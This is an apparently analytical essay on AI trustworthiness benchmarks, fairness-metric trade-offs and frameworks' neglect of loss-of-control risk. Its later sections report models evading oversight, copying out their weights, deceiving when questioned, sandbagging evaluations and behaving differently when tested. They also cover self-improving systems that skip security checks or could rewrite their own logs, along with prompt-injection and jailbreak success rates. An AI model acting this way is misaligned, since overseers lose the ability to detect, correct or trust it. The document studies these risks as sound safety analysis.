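If two benchmarks both measure bias, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing the rankings. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often correlated only weakly. Some of them may be bad tests, or a word such as "bias" may cover several different things, each of which a benchmark can measure properly. Weak correlations alone can't show which explanation is right.

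BBQ tests models for bias with questions about stereotypes, such as who steals things. Each question comes with a short scenario that either contains the answer or leaves it open. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. This is plausible because a careful reader will find the answer, or notice that it is missing, whatever their prejudices. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result reported for recent commercial models, so a company could improve its published bias score by making its model better at reading.

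### Which measures carry over from the loan model

| Property | Loan model | Language model | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Gaps in approval and error rates | The same gaps for yes-or-no decisions; otherwise, mostly agreement with stereotypes and similar tests | Free text has no approval rate and often no single correct answer |
| Robustness to change | Accuracy in a recession | Accuracy on unusual styles of text; admitting ignorance of recent events | Outsiders rarely know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what is new |
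| Robustness to attack | Worst-case accuracy within a limit | Success rates of altered texts and jailbreaks | There is no agreed distance between two texts |
| Privacy | ε and membership inference | Extraction of personal data from training or from the conversation | Failed extraction guarantees nothing |
| Explainability | Shapley values and tests of their accuracy | Usually absent from these benchmarks | Nearly everything |

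Measuring robustness to attack requires a limit on how much the attacker may change the input. The bank can say that a broker may move a score by 10 points. A limit is harder to set for text, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while rewriting the whole sentence may preserve it. AdvGLUE, a benchmark included in DecodingTrust, therefore alters sentences with 14 methods and has people check the results. Wang and colleagues created harder versions by attacking smaller open models, and one attack developed on Alpaca then succeeded 89.2% of the time against GPT-4 on one task. These success rates are for particular attacks, and other attacks could succeed more often. Nobody sets a limit for jailbreaks, since the attacker can type anything.

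Differential privacy can in principle be applied to models trained on web text, but it requires control over training and a decision about what counts as one person's data. A bank can use each customer's record, but facts about one person on the web can be scattered across thousands of pages, many written by other people, so removing one document would not remove all the information about that person.

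The bank also eventually learns whether its approved borrowers defaulted. For free text, another language model often scores the output. Deniz and colleagues scored their full set of tests with two general-purpose language models and found almost perfect agreement. This suggests the scoring is consistent, but both models could miss the same problems.

Some AI systems now change after testing, so they need retesting after each substantial change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that use experience to revise their own prompts, memories, tools or even their methods of improvement. In one experiment it describes, contaminated tasks led such a system to instruct its agent to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further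 improvement on clean tasks. Testing the original version would not have revealed this.

### What a single score hides

Many benchmarks combine their dimensions into one overall score, often a simple average. The table shows some DecodingTrust results for two OpenAI models and the smallest chat version of Meta's Llama 2, on a scale where 100 is best. The last two rows give averages calculated from the eight scores.

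| | Llama 2 7B Chat | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 80.00 | 47.00 | 41.00 |
| Stereotypes | 97.60 | 87.00 | 77.00 |
| Adversarial robustness | 51.01 | 56.69 | 64.04 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar data | 75.65 | 73.58 | 87.55 |
| Robustness to misleading examples | 55.54 | 81.28 | 77.94 |
| Privacy | 97.39 | 70.13 | 66.11 |
| Machine ethics | 40.58 | 86.38 | 76.60 |
| Fairness | 100.00 | 77.57 | 63.67 |
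| Average of all eight | 74.7 | 72.5 | 69.2 |
| Average without fairness | 71.1 | 71.7 | 70.0 |

Llama 2 has the highest average, partly because it scored 100 for fairness. Three other small models, MPT-7B, Falcon-7B and RedPajama-7B, also scored 100. The score is 100 minus the average gap in "yes" answers between groups, so a model that gives everyone the same answer scores 100. The bank would get the same score if it rejected all 1,000 applicants. Wang and colleagues warn that a higher fairness score also indicates weaker prediction. Without the fairness row, GPT-3.5 comes first and all three models are within two points of each other.

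An average also lets a strength in one area compensate for a weakness in another. In TrustGen, the image generators SD-3.5-large and HunyuanDiT have almost identical averages, 68.92 and 68.84. But SD-3.5-large scores 47 for safety and 85 for privacy, while HunyuanDiT scores 64 and 63. A children's publisher would have good reason to prefer HunyuanDiT for its safety score, and a hospital to prefer SD-3.5-large for its privacy score.

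An overall score can also hide changes between versions of one model. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026), a study of small language models, includes versions of Google's Gemma-1.1-7B that researchers had shrunk by removing some of its internal connections. One version's overall score fell only from 64.0% to 61.4%, while its privacy score fell by 7 points and its fairness score rose by 10. GPT-5 ranked first in aiXamine with an overall score 3.8 points higher than its predecessor's, but its privacy score was 21.7 points lower.

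Averaging would be easier to defend if the dimensions all reflected one underlying quality, as several exam papers can all reflect mathematical ability. There is some evidence of a common factor. For models that handle images and text, *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.69 between general capability and overall trustworthiness. But most of the individual aspects correlated only weakly with each other, and Deniz and colleagues found privacy almost unrelated to their other dimensions.

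The weights are also a value judgement, even when every dimension gets the same weight. Deniz and colleagues recalculated their ranking for six types of user and with 10,000 random sets of weights. Models mostly stayed in the same broad tier, but their order within a tier depended on the weights. A buyer can therefore put some trust in the difference between a top model and a poor one, but little in that between first and third place.

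Converting a result to a score out of 100 can also make it look better than it is. Deniz and colleagues score fairness as 1 minus Cramér's V, a standard measure of how strongly two things are associated. The loan model approves 62% of one group and 40% of the other, and its V is 0.22. It would score 78 out of 100 by both this method and the DecodingTrust formula, which sounds respectable despite the gap in approval rates.

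*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring eight dimensions, including transparency, separately on a scale from 0 to 4, each with a margin of uncertainty. Evaluators mark a dimension they could not test as "not applicable" rather than giving it a zero. Anyone who needs a single number for a decision has to choose the weights before scoring and justify them. The framework puts privacy and resistance to attack under safety, so its robustness score is not comparable with the one in DecodingTrust.

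The framework also has vetoes for critical failures. If 20% or more of an agent's actions are unsafe, its safety score is 0 regardless of its other safety results. This threshold seems generous, since a bank's agent could act unsafely 19% of the time without triggering the veto. Raza and colleagues have yet to validate the framework on systems in use.

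## When the properties conflict

Improving one property of an AI system can make another worse. Some of the conflict between fairness metrics follows from arithmetic and holds for any model. The evidence for conflict involving the other properties comes mostly from experiments, and researchers disagree about how much of this conflict better data and modelling could remove.

### Why the fairness metrics clash

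The bank can't close every gap in its loan model at once, because the rates behind the fairness metrics depend on each other. Let N be the number of applicants in a group, p the share of them who would repay, and PPV (positive predictive value) the precision. TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Then:

- approved repayers = N × p × TPR
- approved defaulters = N × (1 − p) × FPR

Precision is the share of approved applicants who repay, so for every approved repayer there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV approved defaulters. Therefore:

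N × (1 − p) × FPR = N × p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by N × (1 − p) gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Chouldechova (2017) used this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to show that the metrics conflict. It holds regardless of how anyone makes the decisions, so it applies to loan officers as much as to neural networks.

In the loan data, p is 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B. Suppose the bank achieves 85% precision and an 85% true positive rate in each group. The last two factors then multiply to 0.15, so the false positive rate has to be 1.5 × 0.15 = 22.5% in group A and 0.667 × 0.15 = 10% in group B. The bank therefore approves 45 of A's 200 defaulters and 30 of B's 300. It can equalize the false positive rates only if precision or the true positive rate differs between the groups.

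Equalised odds also conflicts with demographic parity. If the true and false positive rates are the same in both groups, the approval rates differ by the difference in p multiplied by (TPR − FPR). With rates of 85% and 15%, that is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 points. The gap disappears only if the model approves defaulters as readily as repayers, in which case the bank might as well draw lots. (Equal approval rates and equal precision can coexist. If the bank approved 40% of each group with 85% precision, it would turn down 130 of A's 300 repayers and 30 of B's 200.)

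Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. In the Florida data they were arguing over, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal precision had to have unequal error rates.

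Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. They considered three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated in each group, so that about 70% of the people with a score of 70% repay.
- Repayers have the same average score in both groups.
- Defaulters have the same average score in both groups.

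All three conditions can hold only if the groups repay at the same rate or the data allows perfect prediction. They can hold approximately only if the data comes close to one of those exceptions. The identity has the same exceptions. If p is equal in both groups, the first factor is equal too. If prediction is perfect, precision is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups.

### What privacy and robustness cost

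The best-known experiments on the other conflicts date from 2018 to 2020 and used models much smaller than today's, mostly to classify images or tabular data.

Privacy can conflict with fairness. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained models to recognise handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and leaving the other digits alone. Without differential privacy, the model recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. With it, the model still recognised 98% of 2s but only 77% of 8s, even though the privacy guarantee was not strong. Its ε was 6.23, which allows the probability of an outcome to change about 500-fold.

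This happens because private training caps each record's influence and adds noise. The cap most affects unfamiliar examples, which would otherwise have the most influence. A batch of 256 images also contained only two or three 8s to offset the noise. With the cap but no noise, accuracy on 8s was 93%.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to classify gender from 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, and found that differential privacy reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. Group size is not the only factor. In a test on wildlife photographs, a differentially private model did well on reptiles even though it was trained on relatively few pictures of them.

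Making a model more robust to attack lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly finds the small changes that most increase the model's error and trains it on the altered examples. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The limit in the table is how far an attacker may change each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

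| Attacker's limit | Ordinary accuracy: standard training | Ordinary accuracy: adversarial training | Accuracy under attack: standard training | Accuracy under attack: adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.2% | 89.6% | 1.0% | 69.9% |
| 4 | 92.2% | 86.5% | 0.1% | 57.8% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 79.6% | 0.0% | 41.9% |

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that in some tasks the conflict is unavoidable, however much data there is. In their example, one feature gives the right answer 95% of the time, and an attacker can't reverse it. Many other features are each barely informative but almost always right when combined, and an attacker can shift each of them slightly. Any model with 99% ordinary accuracy has to rely on these weak features, and its accuracy under attack is at most 19%. A lender might face a similar conflict if a customer's repayment record is hard to fake but dozens of small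 clues in the application form are easy to adjust.

The conflict doesn't always appear. With little training data, adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits. It also made the models easier to interpret, because the pixels that most affected their output matched what a person would look at.

The loss of accuracy is also uneven. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared the classes in CIFAR-10, which all have the same number of images. Adversarial training raised the error rate on cars from 1.8% to 6.1%, and on cats from 11.3% to 34.8%. Under attack, it reduced the error rate from 100% to 34.3% for cars but only to 82.7% for cats. Cats were harder to classify from the start, and adversarial training tends to favour the easier classes.

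This evidence comes from images of cats and cars rather than groups of people, so it applies only indirectly to lending. Self-employed applicants might be the bank's equivalent of cats, because their incomes are harder to assess. Several teams, including Xu and colleagues, have proposed remedies, but *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still describes the results as unsatisfactory.

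### Explanations that leak data

Explaining a model's output may reveal information about its training data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested this with membership inference. Their attacker saw a gradient explanation, which shows how much the output would change if each feature changed slightly. Training tends to move a model's decision boundary away from the training records, so small changes to those records affect the output less. The attacker therefore guessed that a record was in the training data if its explanation contained only small values.

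The attack worked on shopping histories and hospital stays in Texas, where the records had hundreds or thousands of features and the models had largely memorised them. It did no better than guessing on census incomes and readmissions of diabetic patients, which had fewer features. A loan model with a couple of dozen features is probably closer to the second pair.

Explanations that cite past cases are riskier. Shokri and colleagues trained simple models on 2,000 people's records and had each explanation list the five training records that most influenced the decision. In the readmissions data, 63% of the patients appeared in the explanation of their own case, which confirmed that they were in the training data. For children under ten, who were 0.2% of the patients, the figure was 100%. In the census data, it was 21% overall, 40% for Asian and Pacific Islander people and 16% for black people,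 so not every minority was more exposed.

Newer work finds that the privacy risk from explanations varies a great deal. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviewed 25 studies and concluded that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works. One attack it covers, by Pawelczyk and colleagues, used explanations that told applicants for home-equity loans what change would have altered the decision. The size of that change helped to reveal whose records were in the training data. On the loan data, the attack correctly flagged 5.1% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. In several other settings, it was close to guessing.

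Defences have improved too. In *DeepLeak* (2026), Benhmida and colleagues tested 15 explanation methods and found up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier attacks had. Their countermeasures cut the leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average.

The review also describes a risk to people who were never in the training data. An attacker can send made-up applications to a service, learn how its Shapley values relate to the inputs, and then infer someone else's private details from their explanation. Luo and colleagues demonstrated this on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. A rejected applicant who posts the bank's explanation online to complain could reveal their income this way.

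Explanations can also weaken security by making a model easier to copy. In one experiment in the review, an attacker needed 1,000 ordinary answers to build a digit classifier with 95% accuracy, but only 10 gradient explanations. A dishonest broker with a copy of the loan model could test ways of rearranging a client's debts without sending the bank any suspicious applications.

### Explanations that mislead

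Explanations can also give a false picture of a model's fairness. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a lending model that decided by gender alone and then disguised it. Of the two popular explanation methods in the title, LIME fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour around one case, and SHAP estimates Shapley values. Both feed the model altered versions of an applicant, many of which don't look like real people. For example, a 22-year-old might have 30 years of work experience.

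Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise these artificial applicants. Their model classified real applicants by gender and artificial ones by loan payments relative to income. On a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, LIME ranked the payments as the most important feature for 91% of the test cases, and SHAP did so for 85%. The version built to fool SHAP matched the gender rule for only 80% of real applicants.

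A regulator could catch this lender without using an explanation of the model, by comparing how many real men and women it approved. The experiment is therefore a good reason to measure outcomes directly rather than treat an explanation as proof of fairness. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack.

The weakness that makes LIME easy to fool, its reliance on artificial cases that the model has learned nothing about, may also protect privacy. Shokri and colleagues found that LIME did not help their attacker, and suspected that this reliance was the reason.

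### The evidence for language models

Researchers know less about these conflicts in language models. *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-offs in foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models, as under-explored compared with those in older systems. None of the 25 studies that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed includes an attack on a model that works with text.

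Much of the newer evidence consists of benchmark scores, which can show that one property improved while another got worse, but rarely show why. For example, OpenAI changed many things between GPT-5 and its predecessor, so the two models' aiXamine scores don't show that the general improvement caused the drop in privacy.

The pruned versions of Gemma are closer to an experiment because they all came from one model, but the version that lost privacy and gained fairness did so as a side effect of becoming smaller. To test for a trade-off directly, researchers would have to train the same language model with and without a privacy or fairness measure and compare the rest of its behaviour.

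In one well-known case, fairness conflicted with accuracy. Google tried to make the people in Gemini's images more diverse, and the system produced historically inaccurate pictures. Binkyte and colleagues blame a careless fix, since a model could in principle vary the people in a picture of a modern office but not in a historical scene.

### How much of the conflict is avoidable

Binkyte and colleagues think many trade-offs come from training models on correlations without asking what causes them. In *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* (2026), they describe each property as a demand that a model's behaviour stay stable when something changes:

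- Fairness requires stability when a person's group changes.
- Privacy requires it when one person's record enters or leaves the training data.
- Robustness requires it when conditions change.
- Explainability requires the model to respond predictably to relevant changes and ignore irrelevant ones.

Ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicted well in past data, including patterns that violate fairness, robustness, privacy or explainability. A causal model sets out which factors influence which others, so developers can block some influences and keep the rest.

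Suppose members of group B tend to live in certain postcodes and also have lower incomes. Forcing equal approval rates would suppress the effect of both. With a causal model, the bank could block the effect of postcode but keep the effect of income, which directly affects whether someone can afford a loan. The bank would then lose less accuracy. If the postcodes had predicted defaults only because a local factory closed during those ten years, blocking their effect would also make the model more robust.

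Binkyte and colleagues report a simulation in which causal knowledge improved all four properties without reducing accuracy. But they knew what caused what because the data was synthetic. A bank usually doesn't know this, and the researchers acknowledge that observational data alone generally can't establish it. The bank also has to decide which influences are acceptable. If group B earns less because employers discriminate against it, some people will object to income affecting the bank's decisions as well, and the causal model can make that disagreement easier to locate but can't resolve it.

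Better prediction can narrow the gap between the groups' false positive rates, although no modelling technique changes the arithmetic of the fairness metrics. If precision and the true positive rate were 95% in both groups instead of 85%, the false positive rates would be 7.5% and 3.3%, and the gap would shrink from 12.5 points to about 4.

Better data can also change p itself. Binkyte and colleagues suggest that heavier policing of black neighbourhoods may have distorted the COMPAS data, in which case part of the recorded difference in reoffending was a difference in who got caught. The bank might find that it charged group B higher interest, which made repayment harder.

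More data helps with some conflicts more than others. Collecting more records from a small group should reduce the damage from differential privacy, since the scarcity of 8s caused much of the problem. It would help less with the cats in CIFAR-10, which were as numerous as the cars, and not at all in the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed.

### What the frameworks tell the bank to do

NIST expects trade-offs and names several, including one between privacy and interpretability. It also warns that when data is sparse, protecting privacy can reduce accuracy and so affect fairness, as happened with the digit 8. Measurement alone can't settle such a conflict, so NIST advises organisations to consult people with different interests and expertise and resolve it in a way that is "both transparent and appropriately justifiable" in the context.

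The HLEG goes a little further in its passage on trade-offs, where it treats some rights, such as dignity, as absolute and says to stop if no trade-off is ethically acceptable. But this rules out very little for a lender, because a gap in approval rates would seldom count as a violation of dignity.

The table shows what might happen to the 1,000 applicants if the bank keeps its loan model and changes only the cut-off score for each group.

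| What the bank equalises | Approved (A, B) | Repayers turned down (A, B) | Approved borrowers who default (A, B) | Total defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 310, 200 | 10%, 20% | 12.9%, 20% | 80 |
| True positive rates | 310, 250 | 10%, 10% | 12.9%, 28% | 110 |
| Precision | 310, 155 | 10%, 32.5% | 12.9%, 12.9% | 60 |
| Approval rates | 255, 255 | 20%, 9% | 5.9%, 28.6% | 88 |

The bank could justify any of these. Equal true positive rates give people who would repay the same chance of a loan, whatever their group. Compared with the current model, 20 more people in group B get loans and repay them, but 30 more people get loans and default, which can hurt them as well as the bank. Equal precision means that approved borrowers default at the same rate in both groups. Equal approval rates might appeal to a bank that thinks its repayment data reflects past discrimination.

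Equal precision also produces the fewest defaults. A bank that chose it for that reason could still write a respectable justification, and neither framework would require a different choice. The 65 repayers in group B whom the bank turned down would probably have preferred another row of the table, but they don't set the cut-off. A bank that followed NIST's advice to consult widely might include someone like them in the discussion, but the advice wouldn't give them a vote.

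The frameworks don't settle the other conflicts either. They don't specify what ε the bank should use, how much accuracy a small group may lose to it, or how detailed an explanation can be before it endangers someone's privacy. Discrimination law may narrow the options, for example by forbidding separate cut-offs for men and women. Where the law leaves a choice, a regulator or court can at least examine the bank's documentation, and this table would show that the bank knew about the 65.

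## Whether loss of control and catastrophic misuse appear

Most trustworthy-AI frameworks wouldn't prompt a bank to check whether the language model behind its customer chatbot could help someone make a pathogen, even if the bank had settled every trade-off between fairness, privacy, robustness and explainability. A laboratory that tests a model for help with pathogens can likewise fail to check whether the model gives men and women the same financial advice.

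### Lists from the safety side

Safety researchers have written lists of their own since at least 2016, when Amodei, Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper covers accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. One of its five problems is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated goal in a way its designers didn't want. Another is how to supervise a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or money.

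*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, is broader. It divides research into robustness, monitoring (spotting misuse and hidden abilities), alignment (getting a system to pursue what people want) and systemic safety, which includes using AI to defend computer networks. The Singapore Consensus (2025), which came out of a researchers' meeting that April, sets priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release.

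The International AI Safety Report, whose second full edition appeared in February 2026, reviews evidence and doesn't set an agenda. Its advisers come from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Bengio and colleagues state that it doesn't endorse any particular policy.

### The comparison, risk by risk

In the table, "central" means that the document has a heading, a requirement or a research area for the subject. "Mentioned" means that the subject comes up as part of another subject. "Absent" means that the document doesn't discuss the subject, even if the word appears. A question mark shows a cell that another careful reader might mark differently. Weapons misuse means using AI to help make weapons of mass destruction, and cyber misuse means using it to attack computers.

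| | HLEG 2019 | AI RMF 2023 | Generative AI Profile 2024 | OECD 2024 | Unsolved Problems 2021 | Singapore Consensus 2025 | Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Central | Central | Central | Central | Absent? | Mentioned? | Mentioned? |
| Privacy | Central | Central | Central | Central | Absent? | Mentioned? | Mentioned? |
| Explainability | Central | Central | Mentioned | Central | Mentioned? | Mentioned | Mentioned |
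| Human oversight | Central | Mentioned? | Mentioned? | Mentioned | Central? | Central | Mentioned |
| Weapons misuse | Absent? | Absent | Central | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned | Central |
| Cyber misuse | Absent? | Absent? | Central | Absent? | Central | Mentioned | Central |
| Loss of control | Mentioned | Absent? | Absent | Absent? | Central? | Central | Central |

The HLEG discussed autonomous weapons and told teams to consider dual-use applications and abuse by malicious actors. This falls short of a concern that an AI system might help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. In the AI RMF, NIST treats security mainly as protecting AI systems from attackers, as does the OECD, which is a different problem from preventing attacks that people carry out with AI.

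Loss of control is the hardest row to mark. The HLEG has a short paragraph and a footnote on long-term concerns, which is enough to count as "mentioned". NIST and the OECD say people should be able to override or shut down a system that misbehaves, but neither describes a system that resists this. A generous reader would mark both cells "mentioned".

The human oversight cells for NIST are doubtful because NIST spreads the subject over several steps and an appendix. The nearest heading in the Generative AI Profile is about people relying too much on a system. Hendrycks and colleagues cover oversight under monitoring, and loss of control under alignment and hidden abilities. Bias and privacy are central to none of the three safety documents, but they are hard to mark because they can appear as examples of harm without being a subject.

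The frameworks and the safety documents therefore each omit some of the other's concerns, but the frameworks omit more. Nine of the twelve cells for the four frameworks and three severe risks are "absent", compared with two of the twelve for the three safety documents and four ordinary concerns. The question marks could change either count, though probably not enough to eliminate the difference.

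The counts also make the safety side look a little better than it is, because the two sides can use the same word for different work. Safety researchers mostly study a model's internal workings to find out whether it is hiding something. This is a kind of explainability, but a rejected borrower wouldn't learn from it what to change.

An omission matters more in a framework than in a research agenda. Researchers may choose their subject, but an organisation that lists what an AI system needs before people rely on it encourages readers to think that a system that meets every requirement is ready.

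NIST added the misuse of AI for weapons and cyberattacks to its framework with the 2024 profile, but the HLEG's document is still the only one of the four that mentions loss of control, in one paragraph. Other official documents now include it, including China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*.

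### Why the frameworks leave severe risks out

Omitting loss of control and catastrophic misuse from a framework does no harm for most AI systems. A credit model with twenty inputs can't design a virus or copy itself to another server, so a bank would waste its time writing about either risk. Several practices that suit such a model work badly for a more general one.

Trustworthy AI frameworks often assess a single application with a stated purpose. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a recent framework from India, begins with education and lending. It counts something as an AI safety risk if a new version of the system could conceivably reduce it. Bias from skewed data qualifies, as does a deepfake made by a malicious user, because better safeguards could have blocked it. The deliberate use of an autonomous weapon in war does not qualify, because the system performs as designed.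 *ASTRA* also excludes job losses, digital addiction and similar systemic risks, although it counts these among the most existential threats from AI.

A model that helps someone make a pathogen would be in scope under the deepfake rule. The cloud agent that hides copies of itself would also be in scope, at least in principle, because a better-trained version might not do that. But releasing a better version solves the problem only if someone can still replace the old one.

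A review of one application can also miss what the underlying model does elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues describe research in which models given extra training in writing insecure code later gave malicious advice on unrelated topics. A bank reviewing a coding assistant built on such a model would test its code but would have no particular reason to ask it for medical advice.

NIST's criterion that a system be safe "under defined conditions" is also hard to apply when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Anyone can then download the model, change it and run it under conditions they choose. Some developers try to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge before release, but Bengio and colleagues report that others have reversed this by training the model on fewer than 100 examples.

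The reliance on evidence of past harm explains a good deal, but NIST hasn't applied it evenly. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the Generative AI Profile, leaves out speculative risks from future systems, yet its entry on weapons starts with what generative AI may do "in the future". The entry also reports research in which language models gave minimal help with biological threats beyond what a search engine would give. The weapons risk was therefore close to speculative by NIST's own standard. Perhaps NIST included it because people have built and used such weapons without AI, so that only AI's contribution was uncertain, whereas loss of control has no such history.

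Events soon justified including catastrophic misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that by November 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had put stronger safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. An organisation that waited for an incident before acting would not have added these safeguards.

Waiting is worse for loss of control because, as Huang and colleagues point out, people can fully observe it only after it has happened, when nobody can reliably contain the system or shut it down.

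The frameworks also depend on an operator being able to notice trouble and act on it. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) justifies human intervention on the grounds that a system may be unable to "detect or correct errors", which describes a system that fails but not one that works against the people correcting it.

In its one sentence on catastrophe, NIST advises that where "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should cease in a safe manner until people can sufficiently manage the risks. This rule is stronger than those in many companies' frontier safety frameworks. But NIST's only guidance for finding out whether such a risk is present is its general instruction to estimate the likelihood and size of each impact. NIST also concedes that a risk management framework may not be ready to use where people can't yet settle how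 much risk to tolerate.

### How far oversight and robustness reach

Someone who thinks the existing lists are sufficient could argue, with some justification, that loss of control is just a failure of human oversight and that a robust system would stay under control. Oversight rules address the passive kind of loss of control, because a bank whose loan officers stay in practice can take back the decisions it has handed over to AI.

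Robustness testing covers the hijacking of agents through planted instructions and attempts to get round safeguards. The choice of test matters here too. Bengio and colleagues reproduce developers' figures showing that, for models released up to July 2025, attackers who had ten attempts at planting instructions succeeded about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each had about a 6.7% chance of success (0.933^10 ≈ 0.5), so a tester who tried each attack once could report that the model resisted 93% of them.

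Neither property covers the system's aims. NIST takes robustness to mean the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances. An agent that competently pursued the wrong goal in every circumstance would meet this definition, and its robustness would make it harder to stop.

Neither property covers a model that behaves differently during testing, either. The bank's loan model can't do this, because it gives the same application the same score whether an auditor or a loan officer submits it. A language model's input can include signs that the situation is artificial, such as an implausibly convenient password or a company with no other customers. The model may then behave better than it would in use, or it may sandbag, which means underperforming on a test of dangerous abilities.

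Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no harmful behaviour. A standard rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at 3 divided by the number of tests, or 0.3%. This assumes the model would behave the same way in use. If it recognised 900 of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 100 are informative, and the limit rises to 3%. If it recognised all of them, the tests set no limit. The developer usually doesn't know which case applies.

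There is some evidence that models do such things in laboratory settings. Huang and colleagues describe tests in which Apollo Research, a testing organisation, put several frontier models in situations that rewarded misbehaviour. Some models tried to evade oversight or copy out their own weights, and they often kept up the deception when questioned. Huang and colleagues also cite studies in which models underperformed on evaluations to conceal their abilities. The settings were artificial, so the results don't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use. But they do make passing a test weaker evidence for these models than it was for the loan model.

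Human overseers have a related problem, because an officer who reviews an agent's log relies on what the agent recorded, and a system that can revise itself might revise the log. Pu and colleagues warn that if a self-improving system can change its own procedures for auditing or for restoring an earlier version, later changes may weaken the oversight meant to catch them.

### Measuring what the usual tests miss

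Huang and colleagues have tried to measure loss-of-control risk before it happens. They borrowed an idea from criminology, that harmful conduct takes a motive, an ability and weak supervision together. They scored 13 frontier models on 29 tasks covering three factors:

- Misaligned motive includes self-preservation, power-seeking and excessive eagerness to please.
- Harm-enabling capability covers working autonomously, attacking computers, and knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction.
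- Monitoring evasion includes deception, sandbagging and sabotage of controls.

They multiply the three factor scores, whereas most trustworthiness benchmarks average theirs. Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1 and a model scores 0.5 for motive and 0.8 for capability. Its overall score is 0.04 if it scores 0.1 for evasion, and 0.2 if it scores 0.5. A capable model with bad motives therefore gets a low score if it can't avoid detection, which makes sense as long as somebody is monitoring it.

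The team then built 400 simulated cases in which a model had a harmful objective and another model checked its actions afterwards. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the objective and the checker missed it. The overall scores correlated with the models' failure rates at 0.84 on average and 0.57 across individual scenarios. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often, and the difference was in evasion. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen models made them both more capable and worse motivated.

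The correlation is imprecise because it comes from only 13 models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.54 to 0.95. Five of the models are versions of Qwen. The same team designed the scores and the scenarios, and built each scenario from the aspects it had scored. The result shows that tests needing few resources can predict the results of simulations needing many more, but nobody can check yet whether either predicts a real loss of control. Still, the tests cover motives and evasion, which fairness metrics, adversarial accuracy and ε don't.

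### The Berkeley profile

*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022), from the University of California, Berkeley, is the most thorough attempt to put both sets of risks into one framework. It gives guidance on catastrophic risks to accompany the framework that NIST was then drafting. Hendrycks was also first author on *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, so at least one researcher has worked in both traditions.

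That guidance grew into a profile of the AI RMF for developers of the largest general-purpose models. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) kept NIST's four functions and their numbered steps, and marked some steps as the minimum that every user of the profile should carry out. A company about to train a larger successor to its current model might, for example, decide to follow these steps.

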